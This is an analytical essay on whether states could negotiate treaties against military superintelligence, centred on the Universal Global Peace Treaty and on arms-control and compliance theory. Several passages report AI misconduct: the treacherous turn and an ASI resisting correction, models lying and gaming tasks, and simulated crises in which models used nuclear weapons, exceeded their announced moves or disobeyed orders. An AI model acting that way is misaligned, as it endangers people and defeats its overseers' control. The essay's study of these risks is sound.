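# Treaties to prevent or prohibit military artificial superintelligence, and whether states could negotiate them

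## Military superintelligence and the kinds of treaty proposed against it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, including those that decide wars, such as planning campaigns, designing weapons, breaking into computer networks and misleading an enemy. Nobody has built an ASI, but several large companies are trying to. There is a small literature on whether states could agree by treaty to keep such a system out of war, or to prevent its creation. In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) propose that states renounce war with one another, partly to reduce the danger from ASI. They present their plan as compatible with a 2018 proposal for a UN treaty under which states would create only altruistic superintelligences. In *An International Agreement to Prevent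 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that states stop building toward ASI until someone can show how to do it safely.

A treaty's definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) matters because inspectors and lawyers have to apply it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it loosely as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Scher and colleagues begin with a very similar definition, but their draft treaty defines ASI by what it could do, as any AI whose superhuman cognitive performance would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This makes clear what they fear, but nobody could safely test whether an AI meets the definition, so the draft restricts earlier and more measurable steps, such as large training runs. They also distinguish ASI from artificial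 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across all cognitive domains, which they expect to come first.

American officials now use a term that is easily confused with ASI. After the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes this as Trump's preferred name for the technology. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the two governments plan is therefore about AI in general, and is not evidence that they are negotiating over ASI.

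### What militaries use AI for in 2026

Most military AI today sorts information and makes suggestions. The best-known example, the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources and helps soldiers find targets. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons during the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post attributed that pace partly to AI, as quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026).

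Maven is now in routine use. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, and NATO bought a version in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The news site Space War reports that Israeli forces used a program called Lavender, which had some margin of error, to identify targets in Gaza. Some militaries also have decision-support systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapon systems, which *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

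These tools are a long way from superintelligence. They do particular jobs inside an organisation that people run, and people choose whom to fight and why. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has confirmed that the command uses AI but added that humans make the final decisions to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI Drones and the War in Iran*. An ASI could do the work of analysts, planners and weapons designers better than people do. It could also do the commander's work, if a government let it or failed to prevent it.

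The line is less clear than it looks, though, because a human can formally keep the final say while doing less and less of the thinking. A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants at the first UN-sponsored meeting on military AI, in June 2026, worried that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgment.

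*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers told five off-the-shelf language models to act as military or foreign-policy leaders of imaginary nations. Another model simulated the consequences of their choices, which ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. All five escalated at the start. Peaceful moves outnumbered escalatory ones, but most of the models produced rare outbursts of violent or nuclear escalation, some sudden and hard to predict. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found similar behaviour, and better reasoning did not eliminate it. These were games played by models that are now old, so they provide little evidence of how often a current system would do the same in a real headquarters. They do give a reason not to assume that more capable models will escalate less.

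Civilian and military AI are also hard to separate. Technology with both uses is called "dual-use", and AI is an extreme case. According to Arab Reform Initiative's *AI and the US-Israel-Iran War*, Palantir announced in 2024 that it had combined Maven with Anthropic's commercial model Claude to support decisions in US intelligence agencies. Claude also writes ordinary office software. A treaty that banned the model would end its civilian uses too, while one that banned only its military use would need inspectors who could tell what people were using it for.

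### Three routes to war

Carayannis and Draper want a treaty to guard against three dangers, and each involves a different decision-maker.

A state might strike before any ASI exists because it fears that a rival is about to have one. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that sole possession of ASI might bring a "strategic monopoly", an advantage so great that other states' nuclear weapons would no longer protect them. A government that expects a rival to gain this advantage may prefer sabotage or an attack on the rival's data centres to waiting. Carayannis and Draper add that a nuclear-armed state might use its nuclear weapons. Preventive attacks have been considered for similar reasons before. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack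 took place. A state could attack even if its rival were not close to ASI, since a mistaken belief that it was would be enough.

In an ASI-enabled war, a state controls an ASI and fights with it. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to hit back after a first strike, which it protects by hiding some of its weapons in submarines and on mobile launchers. An ASI that found those weapons, or designed a missile defence able to stop whatever survived, would remove that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues list both possibilities, along with lesser "superweapons" that would let one state dominate others without upsetting the nuclear balance, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure. They also treat ASI as a way to speed up all future military innovation. Much of this is conjecture, and intelligence alone may not be enough to find submarines, but a rival could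 be frightened without being sure that the system would work.

In an ASI-directed war, the system fights on its own behalf. Carayannis and Draper rely on a 2018 argument by Turchin and Denkenberger that an AI whose goals cover the whole Earth, or require its own long survival, has a reason to defeat anyone who might get in its way, whatever else it wants. It could cooperate with its makers while it was weak and turn on them once it was strong, which AI theorists call the treacherous turn. Carayannis and Draper conclude that an ASI's independence is "almost inevitable" under any internal control mechanism. The argument does not support so strong a conclusion, because it assumes the sort of goals from which the conclusion follows. There is better support for the weaker claim that present training methods give no assurance against such an outcome. Scher and colleagues point out that current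 models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it.

Scher and colleagues also describe a case that fits none of these headings, in which an ASI might destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing another goal, without any state having started a war. A promise of peace between governments would do little to prevent this.

The dangers make each other worse. A state that races to build an ASI for war gives its rivals a reason to strike early, and if it wins the race, the system it trained to defeat opponents could turn against it. Each danger requires a treaty to change the behaviour of a different actor: a frightened government, an ambitious government, or the ASI itself, which would not be a party to the treaty. Carayannis and Draper hope that their treaty would influence even the ASI, which is the most speculative part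 of their case.

### Why rivals arm, and why they might agree to stop

A state that arms only to protect itself can make its neighbours feel less safe. They arm in response, and everyone ends up with more weapons and no more security. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. For example, *Global, selective, or both?*, a paper on cooperation in AI governance, recounts the US National Security Commission on AI's argument that the United States could not safely give up autonomous weapons unless its enemies did too. Those enemies can make the same argument about the United States.

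The logic is easier to see with the choices laid out. Suppose that each of two states ranks the possible outcomes like this, from best to worst:

1. It builds ASI alone.
2. Neither builds it.
3. Both build it.
4. Its rival builds it alone.

Building gets a state its first choice instead of its second if the rival holds back, and its third instead of its fourth if the rival builds too. So each state builds whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with their third choice when they could have had their second. This is the prisoner's dilemma of game theory. A treaty offers both states their second choice instead of their third, but a promise alone will not hold because each state would still prefer to build while the other holds back.

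The ranking is an assumption, however. Scher and colleagues think that AI developers are not on course to make an ASI safe before they build one, and that an unsafe ASI would plausibly kill everyone, including its builders. A government that agreed with them would move "builds ASI alone" from the top of its list to near the bottom. It would then have no wish to cheat, and its remaining worry would be a rival that still thought it could win. How hard the treaty is to negotiate therefore depends a good deal on whether leaders believe anyone can control an ASI.

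States use arms control to bargain over that kind of gap. Fujimoto and Benz define it as diplomacy that restricts the development, testing, production, deployment or use of specific weapons, in order to reduce instability and the risk of conflict. The theory dates from the Cold War. In *The Future of Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that even war is nonzero-sum. One side's loss need not equal the other's gain, so enemies can both benefit by cooperating on some things while competing on the rest. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), from another 1961 book, Schelling and Morton Halperin listed the interests that enemies share: avoiding a war that neither side wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Schelling did not assume that arms control would mean fewer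 arms.

Such treaties do not require the parties to trust one another. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, abolished a class of nuclear missiles and agreed to cut their strategic arsenals while each went on planning for war with the other. They needed a shared interest in restraint and a way to check compliance. Scher and colleagues make verification central to their draft because they also assume the parties would not trust one another. The shared interest can end, though. New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

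### Four kinds of agreement

Proposals for dealing with military AI and ASI fall into four broad kinds, which differ mainly in what a state would have to give up.

| Kind of agreement | What it forbids | What it leaves legal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General peace treaty | War between states, by any means | Having and building AI | Carayannis and Draper's peace treaty |
| Capability ban | Having, building or developing a technology, for any purpose | AI below the banned level | Scher and colleagues' draft agreement |
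| Use rule | Specified uses of a technology | Possession, and all other uses | Limits on autonomous weapons |
| Confidence-building measure | Nothing | Everything | The planned US-China channel for AI incidents |

A general peace treaty addresses the motive for military superintelligence without restricting the technology. Carayannis and Draper evidently think this is not enough, since they pair theirs with a separate convention against cyberweapons and superintelligence weapons. That convention would ban a capability, but only in weapons, whereas Scher and colleagues want to ban any ASI, including one that a company builds to cure diseases. Dual use makes the narrower ban harder to apply, because a system that can plan a research programme can probably also plan a military campaign.

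Rules on use vary in strictness. Bruun and colleagues report growing support for a two-tier approach to autonomous weapons, which would prohibit those that nobody can use in compliance with the laws of war and place limits and requirements on the rest. A permitted-use list is stricter because it names the allowed purposes and forbids or restricts everything else. The rules also differ in legal force. The options at the June 2026 meeting ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people.

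Fujimoto and Benz describe confidence-building measures as reducing risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. A hotline is the classic example. Besides the incident channel, the United States and China agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel might ease the fear of a rival's breakthrough, since a government could ask before it acted. It would not stop the breakthrough, and Berkowitz notes that it is not yet clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it.

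The four kinds of agreement can be compared by whether they would lower the risk of war with or by an ASI and whether states could negotiate them. Those that would lower the risk more tend to be harder to negotiate. A capability ban that everyone kept would deal with all three dangers, but Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for one does not exist. The two countries agreed on the incident channel in one summit, but it does not require either of them to build less.

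## The Universal Global Peace Treaty and its ban on superintelligence weapons

Carayannis and Draper call their proposal the Universal Global Peace Treaty (UGPT) because it covers war by any means, anywhere in the world. It was written by a working group of academics and peace campaigners, including an organisation that has won the Nobel Peace Prize twice. When the paper appeared, the group still had to interest governments in the idea.

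### What states would promise

The draft treaty's main promise is not to declare or wage war on another state. It emphasizes nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war, including war enhanced by AI or ASI. A state that thinks another has breached the treaty by breaking this promise takes its complaint to the United Nations.

The treaty also includes some milder duties. The parties track deaths in armed conflict and commit to gradually reducing them, which provides a rough measure of the treaty's success. They also teach the treaty as part of peace education. Willing governments can add an optional protocol, under which they end civil wars by negotiation, with a peace commission as arbitrator. It makes sense to leave this part optional, since governments fighting rebels rarely welcome outside arbitration. The subject is also large for a protocol, and the Institute for Integrated Transitions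 (IFIT) devotes a whole draft treaty to it, the *Convention for the Support, Protection and Acceleration of Conflict Prevention and Resolution* (2026), which relies on incentives to negotiate and took more than five years of legal research and interviews to prepare.

The UGPT would come into force once 40 UN member states, about a fifth of the total, ratify it. This threshold is taken from the treaty against anti-personnel mines. Carayannis and Draper count around 36 states without armed forces, so nearly all of the first 40 states to ratify could be ones that have no military. They favor a low threshold because they expect more states to join over time. They base this expectation on conforming instrumentalism, the theory that states join treaties partly out of self-interest and partly out of concern for their standing.

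States have already promised most of what the UGPT would require. Article 2 of the UN Charter of 1945 tells members to refrain from the threat or use of force, with exceptions for self-defence and action approved by the Security Council. Carayannis and Draper acknowledge this and present the UGPT as a way to formalise a peace that most states already keep. They argue that the Charter does not symbolise peace strongly enough. But they would also enforce the new treaty through the Charter, so it would add no new means of compulsion, and the United States and China could each veto any UN action against themselves.

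The UGPT therefore mostly adds the counting, the teaching and the symbol. These may be worth having, but they do not deal with the exception for self-defence. Governments that go to war nowadays usually claim self-defence, and one that bombed a rival's data centres to stop an ASI would surely do so too.

### What changed after 2020

The treaty looked quite different in Draper's 2020 preprint, which has the same title as the journal paper. Its main text was largely symbolic. The real obligations were in five optional protocols, and a state had to accept at least one of them:

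1. no nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber war, including ASI-enhanced war;
2. no conventional war between states;
3. no declaring that a state of war exists;
4. a negotiated end to existing international conflicts;
5. a negotiated end to existing civil wars.

A government could have joined by accepting only the third, which would have required almost nothing of it. By Draper's account, the last two major declarations of that kind came in 2008, over the war between Russia and Georgia, and in 2012, over the war between Sudan and South Sudan. The journal version puts the ban on interstate war into the treaty itself and leaves only the ban on civil war optional. Ratification would therefore commit a state to more, and would presumably be harder to obtain. The journal version also adds the weapons convention and drops most of a theory called nonkilling political science, which grades societies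 from those that consider killing beneficial to those committed never to kill.

The largest change is that the journal version no longer relies on a fusion breakthrough as the occasion for the treaty. Draper expected physicists to produce a "burning plasma", a fusion reaction that heats itself, between about 2025 and 2035, and the preprint's abstract proposes using the announcement to promote the treaty. The model was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an unsuccessful American proposal to put atomic energy under UN control. It was never clear why news about fusion would make a government less afraid of a rival's ASI. Researchers at the National Ignition Facility in California reported a burning plasma in January 2022, the same month the journal paper came out, and no peace conference followed. The journal version does not suggest another event that might make governments want a peace treaty.

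### A ban on weapons that leaves civilian ASI legal

Carayannis and Draper modelled the companion Cyberweapons and Artificial Intelligence Convention on the Biological Weapons Convention, and it likewise has 15 articles. In the central article, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" cyberweapons, including those that use AI, or "AGI or artificial superintelligence weapons". The ban therefore covers human-level AI weapons as well as superintelligent ones.

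The proposal draws on two works from 2018, one of which, by Turchin and Denkenberger, supplied the concern about militarised AI. They define militarisation as creating the means to kill an opponent, or to change the opponent's will without negotiating, together with a strategy for winning a contest for world domination. According to Draper's summary, they argue that well-funded militaries would probably build the first ASI because they would move fastest, and would give it the goal of taking over the world. They also consider a slow rise to superintelligence, in which a young ASI might go to war before it could predict the consequences well, and might kill a great many people even while trying to keep casualties low.

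It is now doubtful that militaries will build ASI first, so a ban on military ASI might miss the most dangerous project. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's observation that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI. A company that sells software to offices and hospitals could well build the first ASI, which nobody would call a weapon.

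The other proposal is a UN treaty that would allow only altruistic superintelligences, which Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy called a "Benevolent AGI Treaty". It would also apply to civilian systems, because it concerns a system's goals rather than its owner's purpose. However, someone would have to decide what counts as altruistic, and Carayannis and Draper doubt that politicians would agree. They expect each government to write its own ideology into its ASI. There is also no reliable test for altruism in a machine.

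The companion convention avoids that difficulty, but only by leaving a gap. Suppose a company builds an ASI to discover drugs. The company may keep the system because it is not a weapon. A year later, the government tells the system to plan a war. The same model has received different instructions, with no change to any factory and no new stockpile. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether a state may hold a germ depends on the type, the quantity and whether peaceful work could justify it. Quantity doesn't help distinguish peaceful from military use of a trained model, because one copy can do both jobs.

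Carayannis and Draper describe this danger, which they call political subversion. In their scenario, politicians claim a mandate and have programmers divert a civilian project towards a military goal. The hasty change leaves the system with conflicting goals. It stops trusting its programmers, resists correction and may become hostile to everyone, including the state that wanted to use it. They use the scenario to argue that safeguards built into an AI will not stop determined politicians. It is at least as good an argument against their own convention, because the ASI starts out legal.

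The total ban proposed by Scher and colleagues avoids the gap, but it also gives up whatever good a civilian ASI might do. A narrower fix would be to forbid the military use of any ASI, regardless of who built it or why, but that brings back the problem of checking what people use it for.

### How the treaty would act on each danger

The UGPT is meant to discourage preventive strikes by reassuring states. Carayannis and Draper expect each step, from signing the treaty to falling death tolls, to signal peaceful intentions, making a nuclear-armed state less inclined to treat a rival's ASI project as preparation for an attack.

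This might ease fears about a rival's intentions, but it does much less to ease fears about its power. A government may believe that its rival's present leaders are peaceful and still fear what their successors could do with an ASI, and the convention would let the rival legally go on building a civilian one. Reassurance is also slow, since the paper describes the effect as incremental and 40 ratifications could easily take longer than the race they are supposed to calm.

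ASI-enabled war calls for a different mechanism, because the government has already decided to attack. Here the treaty would worsen the consequences for the attacker. Carayannis and Draper admit that a single rogue state could defeat the treaty's purpose and that the treaty might not stop it. But they argue that once others detected the violation, the attacker would meet universal condemnation and therefore the greatest possible resistance. That resistance would matter in a long war, but much less if the ASI had already disabled the other states' weapons. The treaty might do more good earlier, by giving engineers and officials a legal reason to refuse the work.

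They also hope that the ASI itself would learn from the treaty that humanity wants peace, and might then question an order to fight. They give the example of Iceland, which has no army. An ASI that shared Iceland's outlook would have to overcome strong peaceful principles before it could go to war. That may be true, but the countries nearest to building an ASI are among the most heavily armed in the world.

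In an ASI-directed war there is no government left to reassure or condemn. Everything depends on whether the ASI cares about the treaty.

### Why an ASI might keep a treaty, and why it might not

The argument that an ASI would care about the treaty assumes that it takes some account of what humanity wants, and that a treaty signed by most of the world is good evidence of this, even if the great powers stay out. It also assumes that the ASI sees itself as a member of a world community and would prefer not to be an outcast. Carayannis and Draper go further and suggest offering a young ASI the chance to sign. If it later went to war, it would be breaking a rule it had accepted, and it could expect retaliation and the loss of human cooperation.

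The first premise relies on "coherent extrapolated volition", a term the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2004. It means, roughly, what people would choose together if they were wiser and better informed. An ASI designed to act on this would look for evidence of it, and a peace treaty provides some.

The treaty would not be very strong evidence that people want peace. An ASI would know that most people prefer peace without reading a treaty, and it would also know how often states have broken their promises. A treaty could add a sign that people want peace even when their own government orders a war. If an ASI were built to learn human preferences, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has recommended, and were unsure how much weight to give one government's orders, the treaty might tip it towards refusing them. This is the best case for the proposal, but it is narrow, because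 designers who could build such an ASI would already have solved most of the problem. For an ASI with quite different goals, the same treaty would only be information about what its opponents hope for.

Carayannis and Draper accept the basis of this objection, which makes it hard for them to reject. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality principle, which holds that a superintelligence need not share any altruistic human values. They also concede that there is probably "little hope for much of humanity" if an ASI sees the world purely as a contest for power. They still conclude that the UGPT is likely the only social measure that could dissuade an ASI from a war for domination.

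The 2020 preprint made a weaker claim. In it, Draper adapted a US Senate committee's 1955 remark that work on the Geneva Conventions would be worthwhile if it made the treatment of war's victims only 10% less vicious. The journal paper contains no new evidence to justify the stronger claim.

The premise about standing has a separate weakness, which a little algebra makes clearer. Let C be the value that an ASI puts on continued peace, W the value of winning a war and L the value of losing one. Let p be its chance of winning. Leaving aside any respect for promises, it keeps the treaty if

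C > pW + (1 − p)L.

The threat of retaliation works by lowering p and L. While the ASI is weak, p is small, and it has good reason to sign and comply whatever its goals are. As it grows stronger, p approaches 1 and the condition becomes C > W. It then keeps the treaty only if it prefers peace to victory, and its having signed while weak is no evidence that it does. States mind becoming outcasts partly because they need trade and allies, but an ASI that could win alone might not need either.

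The conclusion changes if no ASI gets that far ahead. Carayannis and Draper mention a proposal for a network of ASIs that police one another. Each would face rivals of similar strength, so p would stay well below 1, and a treaty among them could hold for much the same reasons as a treaty among states. They also suggest applying the theory of the security dilemma to the relationship between humanity and an ASI. This seems more promising than hoping that the ASI will value peace for its own sake.

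### What language models do in simulated crises

Nobody can test any of this on an ASI, so the nearest available evidence comes from experiments in which language models play or advise national leaders. The 2024 experiment in which five models escalated used systems that are now several generations old. Two substantial studies from 2026 are more recent, but at first sight they disagree.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini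 chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices.

The 95% in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is the share of games with nuclear signals or threats. Actual use was still common enough for Payne to describe the models as "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The options included eight kinds of concession, which no model chose in any game.

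The gap between what the models announced and what they did matters more than the totals for the idea of an ASI as a signatory, because a good record on small matters was a poor guide to what the models did when they were about to lose. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At the middle and high levels, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of cases. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, just after its opponent had cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on threats.

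The other study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much more restraint. It put 151 scenarios to eight models as multiple-choice questions, in many variants and five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, though they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22%. The set-up probably explains part of the difference from Payne's results. Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns and could lose, while these answered one question at a time. The two studies also used mostly different models.

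Jensen and colleagues also asked the models about arms control, which is closer to the question of a treaty. The models GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate with agreements about 70% of the time, and ERNIE, the most cooperative, agreed in only 59% of its answers. The yes-or-no format exaggerates this reluctance. In a small sample where the models could reject both options, they did so in 14 of 24 cases, and each time they proposed cooperating with conditions, as many human negotiators would.

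In this follow-up test, a quarter of the models' answers on China's behalf mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. This supports Carayannis and Draper a little, because it shows that a state's declared commitments do enter into the models' reasoning about what it should do. It is less clear whether the commitments restrain the models, since in the main test the models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use for China almost as often as for the United Kingdom.

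Their answers were also unstable in the crisis scenarios, where all five repetitions of a question produced the same answer only 43% of the time. Fujimoto and Benz report that in the 2025 study of twelve models, some disobeyed explicit orders from their supervisor by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, criticise this kind of research because games between language models show how the models behave, not how people behave in a crisis. That objection does not apply here, where the question is how the machine behaves. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. This criticism is harder to answer, because a model asked to play a leader in a nuclear stand-off may simply continue the story as such stories usually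 go.

### Whether texts about peace would change an AI's conduct

Carayannis and Draper expect the treaty to spread through schools, the media and military academies, and they think this cultural change could influence an ASI. The idea has some basis, because language models learn from what people write. Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because the strategic literature covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Governments add to the imbalance by publicly exaggerating how ready they are to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but do not claim to have shown it. They advise strategists to write more about restraint, partly to influence the models that will be trained on their work.

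Some experimental evidence suggests that texts about norms can change how AIs behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to almost nothing. Documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases like those in the test was less useful because it raised the test score without improving the results of separate audits. A peace treaty is more like the constitution than like those cases, so this result is mildly encouraging.

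A treaty might still have only a narrow effect. A model could learn to give favorable answers about it when asked about treaties but ignore it when planning a military operation.

These results don't show how an ASI would behave. The models may have been role-playing when they produced the warlike results, and a more capable system might find better ways out of a crisis than a nuclear threat. The encouraging results come from models that researchers could still test and correct. An ASI would meet situations that no test had covered, and one that was waiting for a better moment to act would pass the tests anyway.

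The training experiments suggest that a treaty could affect an ASI if a developer deliberately trained it on the text, as Anthropic's researchers did with the documents they chose. Without such training, the UGPT would be a few pages among decades of writing about deterrence, and an ASI that came across it would also come across the history of broken treaties. A government that wanted an ASI for war could tell the developer to leave the treaty out of the training.

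## Why states would sign and keep a peace treaty

States keep most of the treaties they sign, even though nobody can force a great power to do so. The reasons matter to Carayannis and Draper because the UGPT would add no new way to force states to comply. It could work only if governments had their own reasons to sign it and to keep complying when war looked advantageous.

### Three explanations of compliance

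Realists think that states sign treaties that suit them and, as Thompson (2009) summarises the view in *The rational enforcement of international law*, comply either when doing so requires no sacrifice or when powerful states promote compliance. A government may sign a treaty that it does not expect to keep, because signing wins public approval and it can decide later, case by case, whether to comply. Carayannis and Draper accept that, if realists are right, every state would sign the peace treaty and then break it, so there would be no point in lobbying for one.

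Rational institutionalists also assume that states act out of self-interest, but they think keeping promises serves that interest more often than realists believe. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman, whose 2008 book Thompson reviews, gives a selfish state three reasons to comply: other states may stop complying in return, punish it, or refuse to trust it in future. Guzman relies mainly on reputation, because the other two often fail. A government is unlikely to mistreat its own citizens because another government broke a human rights treaty, and punishing a violator burdens the state that does it. Guzman argues that a state complies if doing so helps its reputation more than cheating would benefit it in other ways.

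Constructivists doubt that governments always calculate in this way. They think some governments keep a rule because they have come to believe it is right, and others because they want to be counted among the respectable states that keep it. On this view, compliance is normal and violations need explaining.

States generally comply with their treaties, but this does not show who is right, because states choose which treaties to make. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare judging cooperation by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has rehearsed little can still play cleanly if it picks easier music. Governments likewise avoid treaties they would often want to break. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would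 have done without it.

In one model, two countries start with 100% tariffs and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

A peace treaty would require little of most parties and a great deal of a few. Iceland, for example, would give up nothing, but a government thinking of bombing a rival's data centres before the rival finished an ASI would give up what it saw as its last chance of safety. Most states would not have attacked anyone anyway, so the treaty could have an excellent record for decades without showing how those few would behave.

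### What Mantilla found in the archives

Carayannis and Draper take their theory, conforming instrumentalism, from Mantilla (2017), *Conforming Instrumentalists*. Giovanni Mantilla, a political scientist at Cambridge, studied why the United States and the United Kingdom joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners of war and civilians. He used declassified government papers, which are more revealing than the published record of the negotiations. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Preparing for War*, that record contains what each delegation wanted the public to see.

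No single one of the three explanations fitted the papers. Officials weighed costs and benefits, but by Carayannis and Draper's account they referred more pervasively to how their country would look. American officials had "the court of public opinion" in mind when they decided that an enemy's violations would not automatically release the United States from the rules. British officials thought that Britain, as "a civilized state", should take a lead, and this overrode their doubts about whether the rules were workable and whether others would reciprocate. The United States also wanted to ratify before the Soviet Union, to deny it a propaganda victory, but the Soviet Union ratified first, in 1954. Hard self-interest prevailed only on the provisions that the American and British governments found most difficult.

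That last finding is a problem for a peace treaty. A ban on war is a mild provision for a state that plans no war, but about as difficult as a provision can be for a state that fears a rival's ASI. Mantilla's evidence suggests that self-interest would prevail in the second case.

Mantilla's later work, *Lawmaking Under Pressure Symposium* (2021), complicates the theory further. After the Spanish Civil War, a group of smaller European and Latin American states wanted the Conventions to cover civil wars too. Britain and France, which faced unrest in their colonies, strongly opposed this. The Soviet Union backed the smaller states and publicly scorned the two empires. Isolated and embarrassed, British and French diplomats asked for new instructions, and both governments gave way. But the diplomats then worked to ensure that any new rule would rarely apply. The result, Common Article 3, lists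 basic protections for people in conflicts "not of an international character" but never defines such a conflict. Governments could therefore call their own wars "disturbances" or "terrorism", and Mantilla notes that states soon exploited the gap in Kenya, Aden and Algeria.

So shame changed what Britain and France said and signed, but hardly what they wanted. In the Cambridge Political Affairs interview *Dr Giovanni Mantilla*, Mantilla explains that the powerful opponents changed their strategies while their interests stayed the same. Carayannis and Draper mention insincere and grudging compliance, but they put much more weight on the evidence that social pressure gets great powers to sign. The same history suggests that great powers under pressure would also help to write the peace treaty, and would leave it vague where it might bind them, most obviously on self-defence. A clause that allowed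 action against an "imminent" threat from an ASI, without defining the word, would permit the preventive strike that the treaty is supposed to stop.

Pressure sometimes achieves even less. At the 1998 conference in Rome that created the International Criminal Court, the chief American negotiator, David Scheffer, told Washington he was embarrassed to defend an unpopular position. According to Cambridge Political Affairs, officials there refused to change it because they expected a fight in Congress. American negotiators accepted compromises in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, including one that treated wars against colonial rule and racist regimes as international conflicts, but the Reagan administration declined to ratify the protocol. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that this compromise was its main objection. An ASI treaty would be at least as contentious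 domestically as these two were.

The archives leave open some questions that matter for a peace treaty. They show why two governments joined the Geneva Conventions, but complying is a separate decision, often made years later by different people. Both governments were Western democracies that later opened their files, and comparable Chinese files would be much harder to obtain. Most importantly, the Conventions regulate how armies fight, so a government can accept them and still fight every war it wants to. Its own captured soldiers also benefit if the enemy complies. The two countries' reasoning about prisoners doesn't show that they would have given up war itself for the sake of their standing.

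### Two existing bans on war

States have promised to give up war before, which provides better evidence on that point. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, the United States, France and 13 other countries renounced war as an instrument of policy, and almost every other state soon joined. The pact had no means of enforcement. Within 11 years Japan had invaded China, Italy had conquered Ethiopia and Germany had attacked Poland, and all three were original signatories.

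*The Internationalists* (2017), by the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, argues that the 1928 Paris Peace Pact was one of the most successful treaties ever made, though most historians treated it as a failure. Carnegie Council's *Was the 1928 Paris Peace Pact really a failure?* explains their argument that the pact removed states' right of conquest. Before then, any government could lawfully go to war over a debt or a border and keep what it took.

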